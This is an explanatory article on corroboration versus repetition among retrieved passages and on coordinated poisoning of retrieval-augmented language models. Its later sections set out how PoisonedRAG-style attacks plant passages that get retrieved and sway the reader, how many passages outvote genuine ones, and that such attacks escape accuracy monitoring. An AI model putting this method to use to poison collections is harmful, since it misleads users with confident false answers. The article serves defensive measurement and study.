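# Corroboration between retrieved passages and coordinated poisoning of retrieval-augmented language models

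## When agreement between retrieved passages is evidence

On its own, a large language model answers questions from what it learned in training, which stopped at some date and covered some subjects thinly. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step that fetches relevant passages and includes them in the model's input before it answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search with AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing Chat all have this capability (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*).

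Several of the passages retrieved for a question often give the same answer. People treat such agreement as a reason to believe the answer, and language models do too. This is reasonable when their writers reached the answer independently, but not when one person wrote all the passages, which anyone who can add text to the collection can do. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker plants to make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. Coordinated poisoning means planting several passages that support the same false answer to the same question.

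### From collection to answer

A RAG system draws on a collection of texts, such as Wikipedia, a news archive, a company's internal documents or the open web. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard design formally. A component called the retriever turns the question and each text in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores each text by how close its vector is to the question's and keeps the k texts with the highest scores. These top-k passages go to the reader, the language model that writes the answer, along with the question and some fixed instructions.

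A retrieval pipeline can create disagreement between passages merely by where it cuts the text. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, found that Google's short snippets could mislead in this way. For a query about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to conflict, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different company divisions and first car releases. For most of their queries, they therefore downloaded the full pages of the top ten Google results, cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and kept the window from each page that best matched the query.

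An answer-bearing passage states an answer to the question, whether true or false. Only answer-bearing passages can agree or disagree about the answer. Other passages in the top-k may be on topic without answering the question. For example, a search for when the Titanic set sail may return a page about the ship anchoring at Queenstown the next day.

The retriever's score measures how close a text is to the question, not whether the text is true or who wrote it. This matters because strangers can add text to many collections. Zou and colleagues showed that a handful of planted passages can decide the answer. They point out that an attacker can edit Wikipedia, publish fake news or run a website that a crawler will pick up, and that an insider can add documents to a company's private collection.

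### Corroboration, repetition and the odds

Corroboration is support for a claim from passages whose authors reached it independently. Repetition is the same claim appearing in several passages, which also happens when one passage copies another or one author wrote several. The two can be impossible to tell apart from the text alone.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand, and each passage states the true answer with probability p, whichever answer that is. A passage will then state A with probability p if A is true and 1−p if B is true. Reading a passage that states A therefore multiplies the odds of A (the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false) by p/(1−p).

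With p = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. One passage that states A raises the odds from 1 to about 2.33, a probability of 70%. Five independent passages that all state A apply the multiplier five times, which raises the odds to about 69 and the probability of A to about 98.6%.

If the other four passages are copies of the first, the probability stays at 70%. A copy of a passage that states A will state A whether or not A is true, so its multiplier is 1. Most real cases fall between copying and full independence. If a second passage has an even chance of being a copy of the first and otherwise comes from an independent author, its agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.31. The two passages together then give a probability of 75%, compared with 84% for two passages known to be independent.

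When passages disagree, their multipliers offset each other, so only the margin between the two sides matters. Four independent passages against two provide exactly as much evidence as two against none. The lecture slides *Le théorème de Condorcet* give the same formula for the probability that a majority is right, p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m), where p is the chance that a vote is correct and m is the margin.

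Agreement between independent passages is even stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, because passages that err are less likely to give the same wrong answer. Suppose there are four candidate answers, and a passage that errs is equally likely to give any of the three wrong ones. If two independent passages, each correct with probability p = 0.7, give the same answer, that answer is about 94% likely to be correct. Coordinated poisoning removes this advantage because the attacker picks one wrong answer and states it in every planted passage.

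Suppose two of five answer-bearing passages are genuine and state the truth, while the other three are planted and agree on a falsehood. A reader that treats all five as independent sees a margin of one for the false answer and gives it 70%. A reader that knows the three planted passages share an author, but assumes the author was trying to be accurate, counts them as one passage. The margin of one is then for the true answer, which gets 70%. If the reader instead knows that the author would have planted the same answer whether or not it was true, the three passages have a combined multiplier of 1. Only the two genuine passages then affect the odds, and the true answer gets about 84%.

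Whether the attacker planted three passages or thirty makes no difference to that last reader, as long as the genuine ones are still retrieved. But the top-k has a fixed number of places, and if planted passages fill all of them, even the best-informed reader is back at 50% because it has no genuine passages to read.

### Condorcet's conditions

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, whose *Essay* of 1785 applied probability theory to decisions taken by vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern form of his theorem, in which voters choose between two alternatives, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches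 1. At p = 0.7, a single voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%. These figures are lower than those in the previous section because they average over every way the vote might split, whereas the 98.6% applied only to the case where all five agree.

In a passage that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, Condorcet explicitly assumes that voters have equal insight, that no voter influences another, and that everyone votes in good faith. Coordinated poisoning violates the last two conditions. Condorcet did not think that real assemblies met them either. Barnett notes that a later part of the *Essay* covers voters who influence others or act in bad faith, because Condorcet thought the theory could not be applied without accounting for them.

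*La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale* quotes Rousseau's observation that once factions form, there are no longer as many voters as people, only as many as there are associations.

Two passages may not be independent even if neither copies the other. Two authors who never read each other may still work from the same press release, and if the release is wrong, both will be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this is the main flaw in Condorcet's premise, because common causes such as shared evidence or shared methods correlate voters' errors even under a secret ballot. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independent opinion. Which of them applies depends on the causal network through which people formed their views. Comparing the wording of retrieved passages therefore cannot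 establish whether they are independent, since differently worded passages may rest on one source and near-identical sentences may come from authors who separately checked the same simple fact.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a tension between these assumptions. Independence may hold only once the voters' common causes are held fixed, but those causes can include misleading evidence, and where the shared evidence misleads, people are more often wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the majority less reliable. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. Similarly, when most authors have picked up the same popular mistake, retrieving more passages makes matters worse even without an attacker.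 The entry therefore drops the claim that very large groups are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

### One party posing as many

It may be hard for the reader, or the system around it, to check that different passages come from different people. *The Sybil Attack*, by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, addresses this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers belonging to strangers share work over the internet. These networks guard against a faulty or hostile machine by giving the same task to several machines, which doesn't work if the several machines are really one. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities by a single party a Sybil attack, and proved results about how hard it is to prevent.

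Without an authority that vouches for identities, a system can test newcomers only by making each identity use some resource, such as the computing power needed to solve a puzzle. Douceur showed that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the party can reuse its resources and pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does little to help, because a group of attackers large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit as many false identities as it likes. He concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible in a large network with no central authority, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no real network meets.

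In a RAG collection, a passage corresponds to an identity, and its author to the machine behind that identity. Pages that cite one another resemble members who vouch for one another, and a page takes little effort to write. Douceur also showed that if each bad participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction f of false identities tolerates only a fraction f/g of bad participants. A reader that follows the majority of five answer-bearing passages can withstand two bad passages, but not a single bad author who can place three.

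The parallel also implies that some operators can avoid the problem, because Douceur's result concerns systems without a trusted authority, and a company that controls who may write to its document store has one. The open web has at most a partial one. Douceur observed that several systems of his day relied, without saying so, on the organizations that assign internet addresses and domain names, and he warned that a change in those arrangements can undo the protection.

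### Why passages disagree

Retrieved passages sometimes disagree even when none of them is wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed exactly one right answer. A system that treats every minority answer as an error or an attack will therefore suppress correct ones. Cattan and colleagues had expert annotators read the search results for 458 queries and record why any of them conflicted. The results did not conflict for 161 queries. For 115 they gave different but compatible answers, for another 115 they reflected contested opinion or research, for 62 the cause was outdated information, and for 5 it was misinformation. The study also specified how a good answer should handle each cause. Its misinformation category includes both honest error and deliberate falsehood, which need to be separated here because counting passages works against honest error but fails against deliberate falsehood.

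An ambiguous question has several correct answers because it can refer to different people, things or times, or be read in different ways. In police usage, "CI" can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector. A good response gives both answers, says which reading each one fits, and doesn't present them as conflicting. Passages that support one reading are not evidence against the other, so it doesn't matter which reading has more passages.

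In a real dispute, informed people hold incompatible answers. Cattan and colleagues give the example of whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, where some sources report gains and others advise against it. A good answer in such cases describes the disagreement and summarises the positions neutrally. The number of passages on each side mostly reflects who publishes more.

Facts also go out of date. The annotated search results gave the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they were written. The answer should be the current figure, with a mention of older ones if that helps. Most passages can be out of date without anyone poisoning them, because just after a fact changes, nearly everything on record predates the change. Those passages were correct when written, but they agree because they describe the same earlier state of the world,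 so their agreement is no guide to the present one.

Counting the passages that agree works best against honest errors, because other authors are unlikely to make the same mistake and correct independent passages will outnumber the wrong one. For example, one page on the television series *Prison Break* gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of its fifth season. The season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the author probably confused the start and end dates. A good answer gives only the April date, and Cattan and colleagues marked down a response that tried to reconcile the two.

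A system should respond to a poisoned passage as it would to an honest error, by stating the truth plainly and ignoring the falsehood. But agreement is a less reliable guide to the truth when passages are poisoned, because an attacker's errors agree by design. When the system can't tell which side is genuine, admitting the conflict is safer than siding with the larger group. Cattan and colleagues found five cases of misinformation, and suggest that search engines push such pages down the rankings. But they also chose their queries to cover different kinds of conflict, so the count doesn't estimate the natural rate of misinformation, still less the rate in a collection under attack.

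Telling a model why sources conflict improves its answers, but the size of the improvement is unsettled. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the conflict appropriately in 65.7% of their queries with ordinary instructions, and in 88.0% when they told it the cause. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the comparison on 406 of the queries and found a smaller rise, from 87.9% to 95.3%. Their automated judge was more lenient, which left less room for improvement.

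A deployed system has to infer the cause itself. The most accurate model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified it correctly for 70.0% of queries. They also took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one source in each to state a wrong answer. The same model labelled 52.1% of these as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the unaltered originals. Simply counting the passages that support each answer would usually still give the right answer here, because only one passage was false. The experiment did not include a coordinated group of false passages. Removing publication dates made no measurable difference to accuracy. Khatri and colleagues infer that models recognise outdated sources by conflicting values and by phrases such as "former" or "as of", which an attacker can also write.

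## Measuring whether a reader counts copies or independent sources

A reader that weighs passages as evidence should respond to a second independent passage but not to a copy of the first. Testing whether a particular reader does this requires changing its passages and recording how its answers change, because its own account of which passages matter is unreliable. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B which passage's removal would change its answer most, then removed the passages one at a time to check. The model picked the right passage for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine passages.

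### A measuring procedure

Naphade's experiments, on a dataset called GroupQA, supply most of the steps:

1. Take a question with two possible answers and record the reader's answer without any passages, along with the probability it assigns to that answer.
2. Add passages that support the opposite answer, one at a time, and record the reader's answer after each.
3. Do this once with distinct passages from different pages, and once with paraphrases of a single passage.
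4. Start again from a balanced context, in which the reader already has one passage for each answer.
5. Keep the passages the same and reverse their order.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the reader changes its answer. The flip threshold is the average number of passages needed to change the answer, among the questions where it changed. If a reader discounts copies properly, its flip rate should rise as distinct passages are added but stay level as paraphrases are added after the first.

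The choice of wrong answer affects the result. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more often when they already find it plausible. A test that picks wrong answers at random may therefore make a reader look safer than it is.

Distinct and paraphrased passages also differ in detail and clarity, as well as in independence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, control for this more tightly by using paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain a report with the same author and the same result, and they differ only in whether the report relays an earlier observation or introduces a new one. The prompts also give each source's track record, so Bayes' rule determines exactly how far the answer should move. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026)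 also scores models against exact targets, at four levels of dependence between reports from the same source. Tests like these can show whether a reader uses provenance information when it has it, but not whether it would work out the provenance of ordinary web pages.

### Distinct passages against paraphrases

To build GroupQA, Naphade had GPT-4o write yes/no questions in 95 subject areas, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. A script turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept the best-matching paragraph from each page. Two other models labelled which side each passage supported. Naphade then dropped the questions with passages on only one side, which left 1,635 questions and 15,058 passages, or about 4.5 passages for "yes" and 4.7 for "no" per question.

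The main comparison used 200 of these questions and gave four readers only passages that opposed their original answers, up to ten at a time.

| Reader | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrases | Flip threshold, distinct | Flip threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
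| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In every reader, paraphrases of one passage flipped more answers than distinct passages did. When distinct passages did flip an answer, they did so faster. With Llama, distinct passages were more effective for the first one or two passages, and paraphrases were more effective after that. Naphade likens this to the illusory truth effect, the finding in psychology that people rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly, and concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus.

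In a balanced context, fewer answers flipped, and those that did needed more passages. For Llama, paraphrases lost influence faster than distinct passages, though in some of the smaller models paraphrases could still have more influence. The balanced case matters more for poisoning than the one-sided case because planted passages usually have to compete with at least one genuine passage. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage that confirmed it came first.

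Step-by-step reasoning moved the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average, and Naphade infers that the reasoning only rationalises a conclusion the model has already reached. The experiment was a weak test of that idea. The model was asked to reason after it had given its first answer, so the result provides little evidence about models that reason before they answer. An average near zero can also hide individual answers that moved in opposite directions.

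### What the GroupQA result supports

Paraphrases may have produced higher flip rates and higher thresholds than distinct passages partly because the lists of paraphrases were longer. A typical GroupQA question has four or five distinct passages on each side, whereas GPT-4o can write as many paraphrases as the experiment has room for. If the paraphrases flipped every question that the distinct passages flipped, after the same number of passages, then the published thresholds imply that the questions that only the paraphrases flipped took an average of 5.3 passages for Llama, 5.7 for DeepSeek, 6.5 for Gemini and 8.4 for Qwen. All four averages exceed the number of distinct passages available for a typical question.

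A fairer test would stop both lists at the same length. Even with unequal lengths, the experiment is good evidence that repetition affects these readers, because a reader that fully discounted copies would have no reason to change its answer at the sixth paraphrase of a passage when the first five had not changed it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that repetition affects them more than independent support does.

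When Naphade gave the readers all the passages for a question, from both sides, their answers agreed with the majority of passages only 68% to 73% of the time. A reader that simply counted passages would have agreed nearly always, so these readers were not just counting. Only 10% to 22% of their answers differed from the ones they had given without passages.

Going against the majority was not necessarily a mistake, because the side with more passages may often have had weaker ones. The labelling gave 75% of the passages the lowest of three grades for strength of evidence, including 88% of those on the "no" side and 62% of those on the "yes" side, though Naphade considered these grades too subjective to use in the experiments. Many of the questions also have no agreed answer. If a reader changes its answer on whether nuclear power counts as renewable, nobody can mark the new answer wrong.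 GroupQA measures how easily passages sway a reader, which is only part of what an operator wants to know.

The paper's claim that larger models respond less to evidence has weaker support. Naphade fitted a curve to ten models, and it predicts an average shift in probability of about 0.12 for a model of Llama-3.1-70B's size, but the paper reports 0.0074 for that model. A shift that small is hard to reconcile with the model changing its answer on 12% of questions. The reported figure is close to the difference between the model's average probability of "yes" before and after reading, a calculation in which rises and falls cancel out.

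### A second source or a second copy

According to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), Chen, Zhang and Choi found in 2022 that models favour the passages most relevant to the question. Xie and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, found that models favour passages that match what they learned in training, and Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that they favour information that appears frequently. The last two groups also reported, before GroupQA, that models tend to side with whatever most of their passages say. In these experiments, however, a majority of sources was also a majority of copies, so the results couldn't show which one the models were following.

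Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each test showed a model two tables about an invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because the entities did not exist, the models could not answer from memory. Each table carried the name of an invented government body, newspaper, private individual or social media user as its source. The researchers compared the model's answer probabilities with and without these names. They also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option based on its position.

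The models agreed strongly on which sources to believe. Overall, they ranked government bodies first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users below both, and 11 of the 13 models preferred either kind of institution to either kind of individual. Asking a model about its preferences is less reliable than observing its behaviour. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the model's answer significantly contradicted its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

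They then set one table from a government body against a rival claim from social media, in three arrangements:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two users each posted the claim in a table of their own. All 13 models now preferred the users' version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points compared with one user against the government.
- **One user, two tables.** A single user posted the identical table twice. The shift was 30.0 points, although nobody new had backed the claim, and again every model preferred the repeated version.
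- **Two users, one table.** A single table carried both users' names. The shift was 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.

Adding a second copy shifted the models' preference about five times as much as adding a second name. The effect of repetition persisted when the repeated table had no source. Instructing the models to judge the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced it substantially only by combining instructions with fine-tuning, in the one model they retrained.

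This is the clearest evidence that repetition alone can sway a reader, but the setting was far from ordinary use. The copies were exact, the models had to pick an option without reasoning first, and a trivial check could have removed the duplicate tables. An attacker would reword the copies, so the next step is to measure the effect of wording.

### Copies, rewordings and outlet names

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) varied the number of copies, their wording and the names attached to them. They tested models as judges that mark a claim true or false after reading news reports about it, a task close to what a reader does with its passages. The table gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of them.

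| Judge | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models responded strongly to identical text under different outlet names, and a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a single report nearly every time, so repetition could add little. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat discounted identical copies. They raised its acceptance rate from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A reader that discounts only verbatim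 copies therefore has little protection, because an attacker can reword a passage with almost no effort.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies of one report provide only as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims when it saw one report without a note. With the note it accepted none, which means that it treated the note as a warning about the claim. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note. The right benchmark for a labelled group of copies is the reader's response to a single passage, and a reader can miss it by overreacting to the label as well as by counting the copies.

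Forcing a choice between true and false hid some of the effect of repetition. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims given one report and 59% given three copies, a far larger rise than in the forced version. An operator whose system may decline to answer should include that option in the test.

Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three, with phi4's acceptance rate falling from 90% to 50%. A test that used only ten copies would have understated the risk from three.

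Prior knowledge gave some protection. When the false claims contradicted facts the models knew, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of them with no report, 16% with three copies of a report and 31% with three differently worded versions. Experiments on invented people and places isolate the effect of the passages but overstate it for well-known facts, so they are a better guide to obscure or recent ones.

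Schuster and colleagues found that repetition by a single source swayed every model they tested, including Llama 3.2 3B. But in the experiment by Metales and colleagues, a compressed version of that model accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The model had to choose between two rival claims in the first experiment and judge whether a lone claim was true in the second. How a reader treats copies evidently depends on the question as well as the model, so an operator should run the test in the format the system will use.

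Repetition has much less effect when all the passages agree and the reader only has to find the answer in them. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested four small readers on 1,900 questions about invented events, with no false passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8%. The other three readers showed the same pattern. A strong model could answer each question from any one of the documents, so the gain probably came from giving a weaker reader several chances to spot the answer. This benefit comes from variety and doesn't require the documents to have independent authors.

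These results are consistent with GroupQA. Copies have little effect when the retrieved passages don't conflict, but they can change the reader's answer when the passages do. An operator who checked only ordinary accuracy could wrongly conclude that duplicates in the collection are harmless.

### Accuracy and confidence as false passages increase

The experiments so far provide little evidence on how the share of false passages affects answers to real questions with known answers. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Each model answered first without passages, then with three passages of which none, one, two or all were false. Yigit-Sert instructed the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.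 The main measure was the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the model read the passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In both models, overall accuracy fell as the share of false passages rose. If the models had followed the majority of passages, accuracy would have fallen most between one false passage and two, when false passages become the majority. GPT-4o showed no such drop, losing 31 of its 74 initially correct answers with one false passage and 34 with two. Llama's drop between one and two was larger, but only about five questions. Its slight recovery at the end was a single question, too small a difference to mean anything.

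In the first row of the table, GPT-4o lost 28 correct answers without seeing any false passage. Yigit-Sert chose the clean passages by matching keywords on Wikipedia, so some may have been irrelevant. Yigit-Sert also graded the wording of each wrong answer as 0 if it hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. In both models, wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. The scale stops at 2, so wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, and most of them must have been hedged. Many of the 28 losses were probably responses stating that the passages did not support an answer.

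For GPT-4o, false passages added 14 wrong answers to the 28, and they also turned hesitant errors into assertive ones. One false passage among three raised the confidence of wrong answers by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama. This added confidence may harm users more than the additional errors, because a hedged answer at least prompts them to check it. The sample is small and a single author graded the wording, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

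Anyone repeating the test should include the clean condition and subtract its errors. Otherwise, errors caused by irrelevant passages could be mistaken for errors caused by false claims.

### Evidence on newer models

Little published evidence shows how the frontier models of 2026 respond to repetition. The most capable model in the experiments above, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with one altered statement and without varying the number of copies. They took questions that each model answered correctly without documents, edited the evidence to support a specific wrong answer, and counted how often the model adopted it.

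On trivia questions from TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time when its instructions told it to follow the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and about 8% of the time when they let it rely on its own knowledge. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 16% and 6%. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 37% and 25%, and four models trained specifically to search for answers averaged 48% and 38%. The newer general models were therefore harder to mislead than the small models used in most repetition experiments, so the flip rates from those experiments should not be applied to them unchanged. But one sentence in the instructions more than doubled the error rates of both GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a measurement applies only to the instructions used.

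Zhou and colleagues also found that, averaged over all 15 systems, a false statement misled most often near the end of the evidence, less often near the beginning, and least often in the middle. Naphade had found that whatever came first had an advantage. Zhou and colleagues moved a statement within the text, while Naphade reordered whole passages, so both findings may be right, but neither supports a general rule about which position is safest.

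*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) comes closer to the question of repetition with a worked example in which three biased sources favoured the same wrong answer. A simple majority vote chose that answer. GPT-5.4 answered correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The example was selected from cases where at least one of these two models failed, so it shows that a frontier model can agree with a biased majority but not how often this happens.

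## How coordinated false passages win the answer

In the repetition experiments, researchers gave the passages directly to the reader. A real attacker first has to get the retriever to return the planted passages, and can't control which genuine passages it returns with them. The best-known attack under these conditions is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, and researchers usually compare newer attacks with it.

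### What PoisonedRAG requires

The attacker picks a set of questions and a false answer for each. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. When they read the responses themselves, they got similar rates.

In this threat model, the attacker can add a few texts per question to the collection but cannot see the other texts in it, and can neither inspect nor query the reader. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a publicly available retriever. Knowing the parameters made little difference to the main results, so the figures below are for the black-box version.

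Each planted passage has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval.** The passage must be close enough to the question for the retriever to put it in the top-k.
- **Generation.** The reader must give the false answer when this passage is the only one it has.

The generation condition requires a planted passage to make the model give the attacker's answer when no other passage is retrieved with it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that such a passage is also more likely to produce that answer alongside other passages. They wrote each passage separately, so the planted passages are coordinated only in that they all support the same answer.

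Texts that met only one condition usually did worse. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with Wikipedia as its collection, texts written only to be close to the question filled nearly all of the top-k but produced the false answer for at most 3% of questions. Texts written only to convince the reader filled 48% of the top-k and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, texts written only to convince the reader succeeded on every question, because they happened to be close enough to the questions for the retriever to select them.

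### A context with no opposition

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions from each dataset and planted five passages per question. The Natural Questions collection held 2,681,468 clean texts. For each question, the retriever gave five passages (k = 5) to the reader, Google's PaLM 2. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, which pairs Bing queries with web pages.

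The number of planted passages per question equalled the number of places in the top-k. On Natural Questions, planted passages took 96% of the places, or 4.8 out of five on average, and on HotpotQA they took all of them. For most questions, the reader therefore received no genuine passages. The millions of clean texts in the collection made the retriever's task harder, but almost none of them reached the reader to contradict the planted passages. The reader also had instructions to answer from the passages and to say if they did not contain the answer. The 97% therefore measures how often the reader gives the planted answer when its passages agree, and doesn't show that planted passages can outvote genuine ones.

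The effects of varying k and the number of planted passages fit this interpretation. With five planted passages, ASR stayed high up to k = 5 and fell at larger k, as clean texts filled the additional places. With k fixed at five, ASR rose until there were five planted passages, then levelled off because there was no room for more.

The attack also worked on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where ASR was 95% for the Natural Questions targets. Against an agent that searches in several steps, ASR was lower, at 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. For 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted passage only 0.3% of the time, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors overall accuracy would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

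The eight readers in the main experiment, which included GPT-4, all date from 2023 or earlier. ASRs against them on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. Zhou and colleagues found much lower rates for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a different test, so current models might not do as badly.

### What remains when genuine passages are present

Zou and colleagues also measured ASR with a fixed number of planted passages among the five, leaving the other places to clean texts.

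| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| Two | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| Three | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Four | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage among four clean ones succeeded about half the time. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 28 points between one planted passage and two, but by only 8 between two and three. If the reader had followed the majority of passages, the largest rise would have been between two and three. A likely reason it was not is that many of the clean passages did not state an answer, so they did not contradict the planted ones.

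### Votes against passages

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for a question. Three are planted and state the false answer, two are genuine and state the true answer, and the other five are on topic but state no answer. The planted passages make up only 30% of the context, but 60% of the passages that state an answer. This is the three-against-two split from the first section, in which a reader that treats the five answers as independent picks the false one.

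If the top-k contains m planted passages and g genuine ones that state the true answer, planted passages make up m/k of the context but m/(m+g) of the votes. Because the second fraction does not contain k, an attacker who wants a majority of the votes needs g + 1 passages in the top-k, whether k is 5 or 50. Retrieving more passages helps only if some of the additional ones state the true answer. For example, suppose the top ten passages include three planted ones and two that state the true answer. If retrieving ten more adds one that states the true answer and no planted ones, the planted share of the context falls from 30% to 15%, but the false answer's share of the votes falls only from 60% to 50%.

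g is often small. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrieved the top five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions queries from an unpoisoned collection and had GPT-4o-mini judge which passages implied the correct answer. Most queries had fewer than three such passages, and only a few had four. For most questions, then, two planted passages in the top five would at least tie the vote, which could explain why the second planted passage made the most difference on Natural Questions. The number of places an attacker can take also depends on how the system splits documents and reranks passages.

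The same results also fit an explanation without voting, in which each planted passage has its own chance of producing the false answer. One planted passage succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions targets. If each passage had an independent 48% chance, at least one would succeed 73% of the time with two passages, 86% with three, 93% with four and 96% with five. The measured rates were 76%, 84%, 90% and 100%. The fit is also close on MS-MARCO, but on HotpotQA the calculation gives 79% for two passages and 90% for three, well above the measured 64% and 78%.

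The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each additional planted passage also replaced a genuine one. ASR may have risen because more passages agreed on the false answer, because there were more chances to convince the reader, or because fewer genuine passages remained. A better test would add planted passages while keeping the genuine ones, as in the balanced condition of the GroupQA experiments.

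Votes also help explain why retrieving many more passages did not stop the attack. At k = 50, the five planted passages made up only a tenth of the context, but ASR on HotpotQA was still 41%. HotpotQA lists two relevant passages for each question, so if few of the other retrieved passages stated the correct answer, the planted ones may have held about five of every seven votes. But the reader gave the false answer less than half the time, so vote counts alone don't explain its answers.

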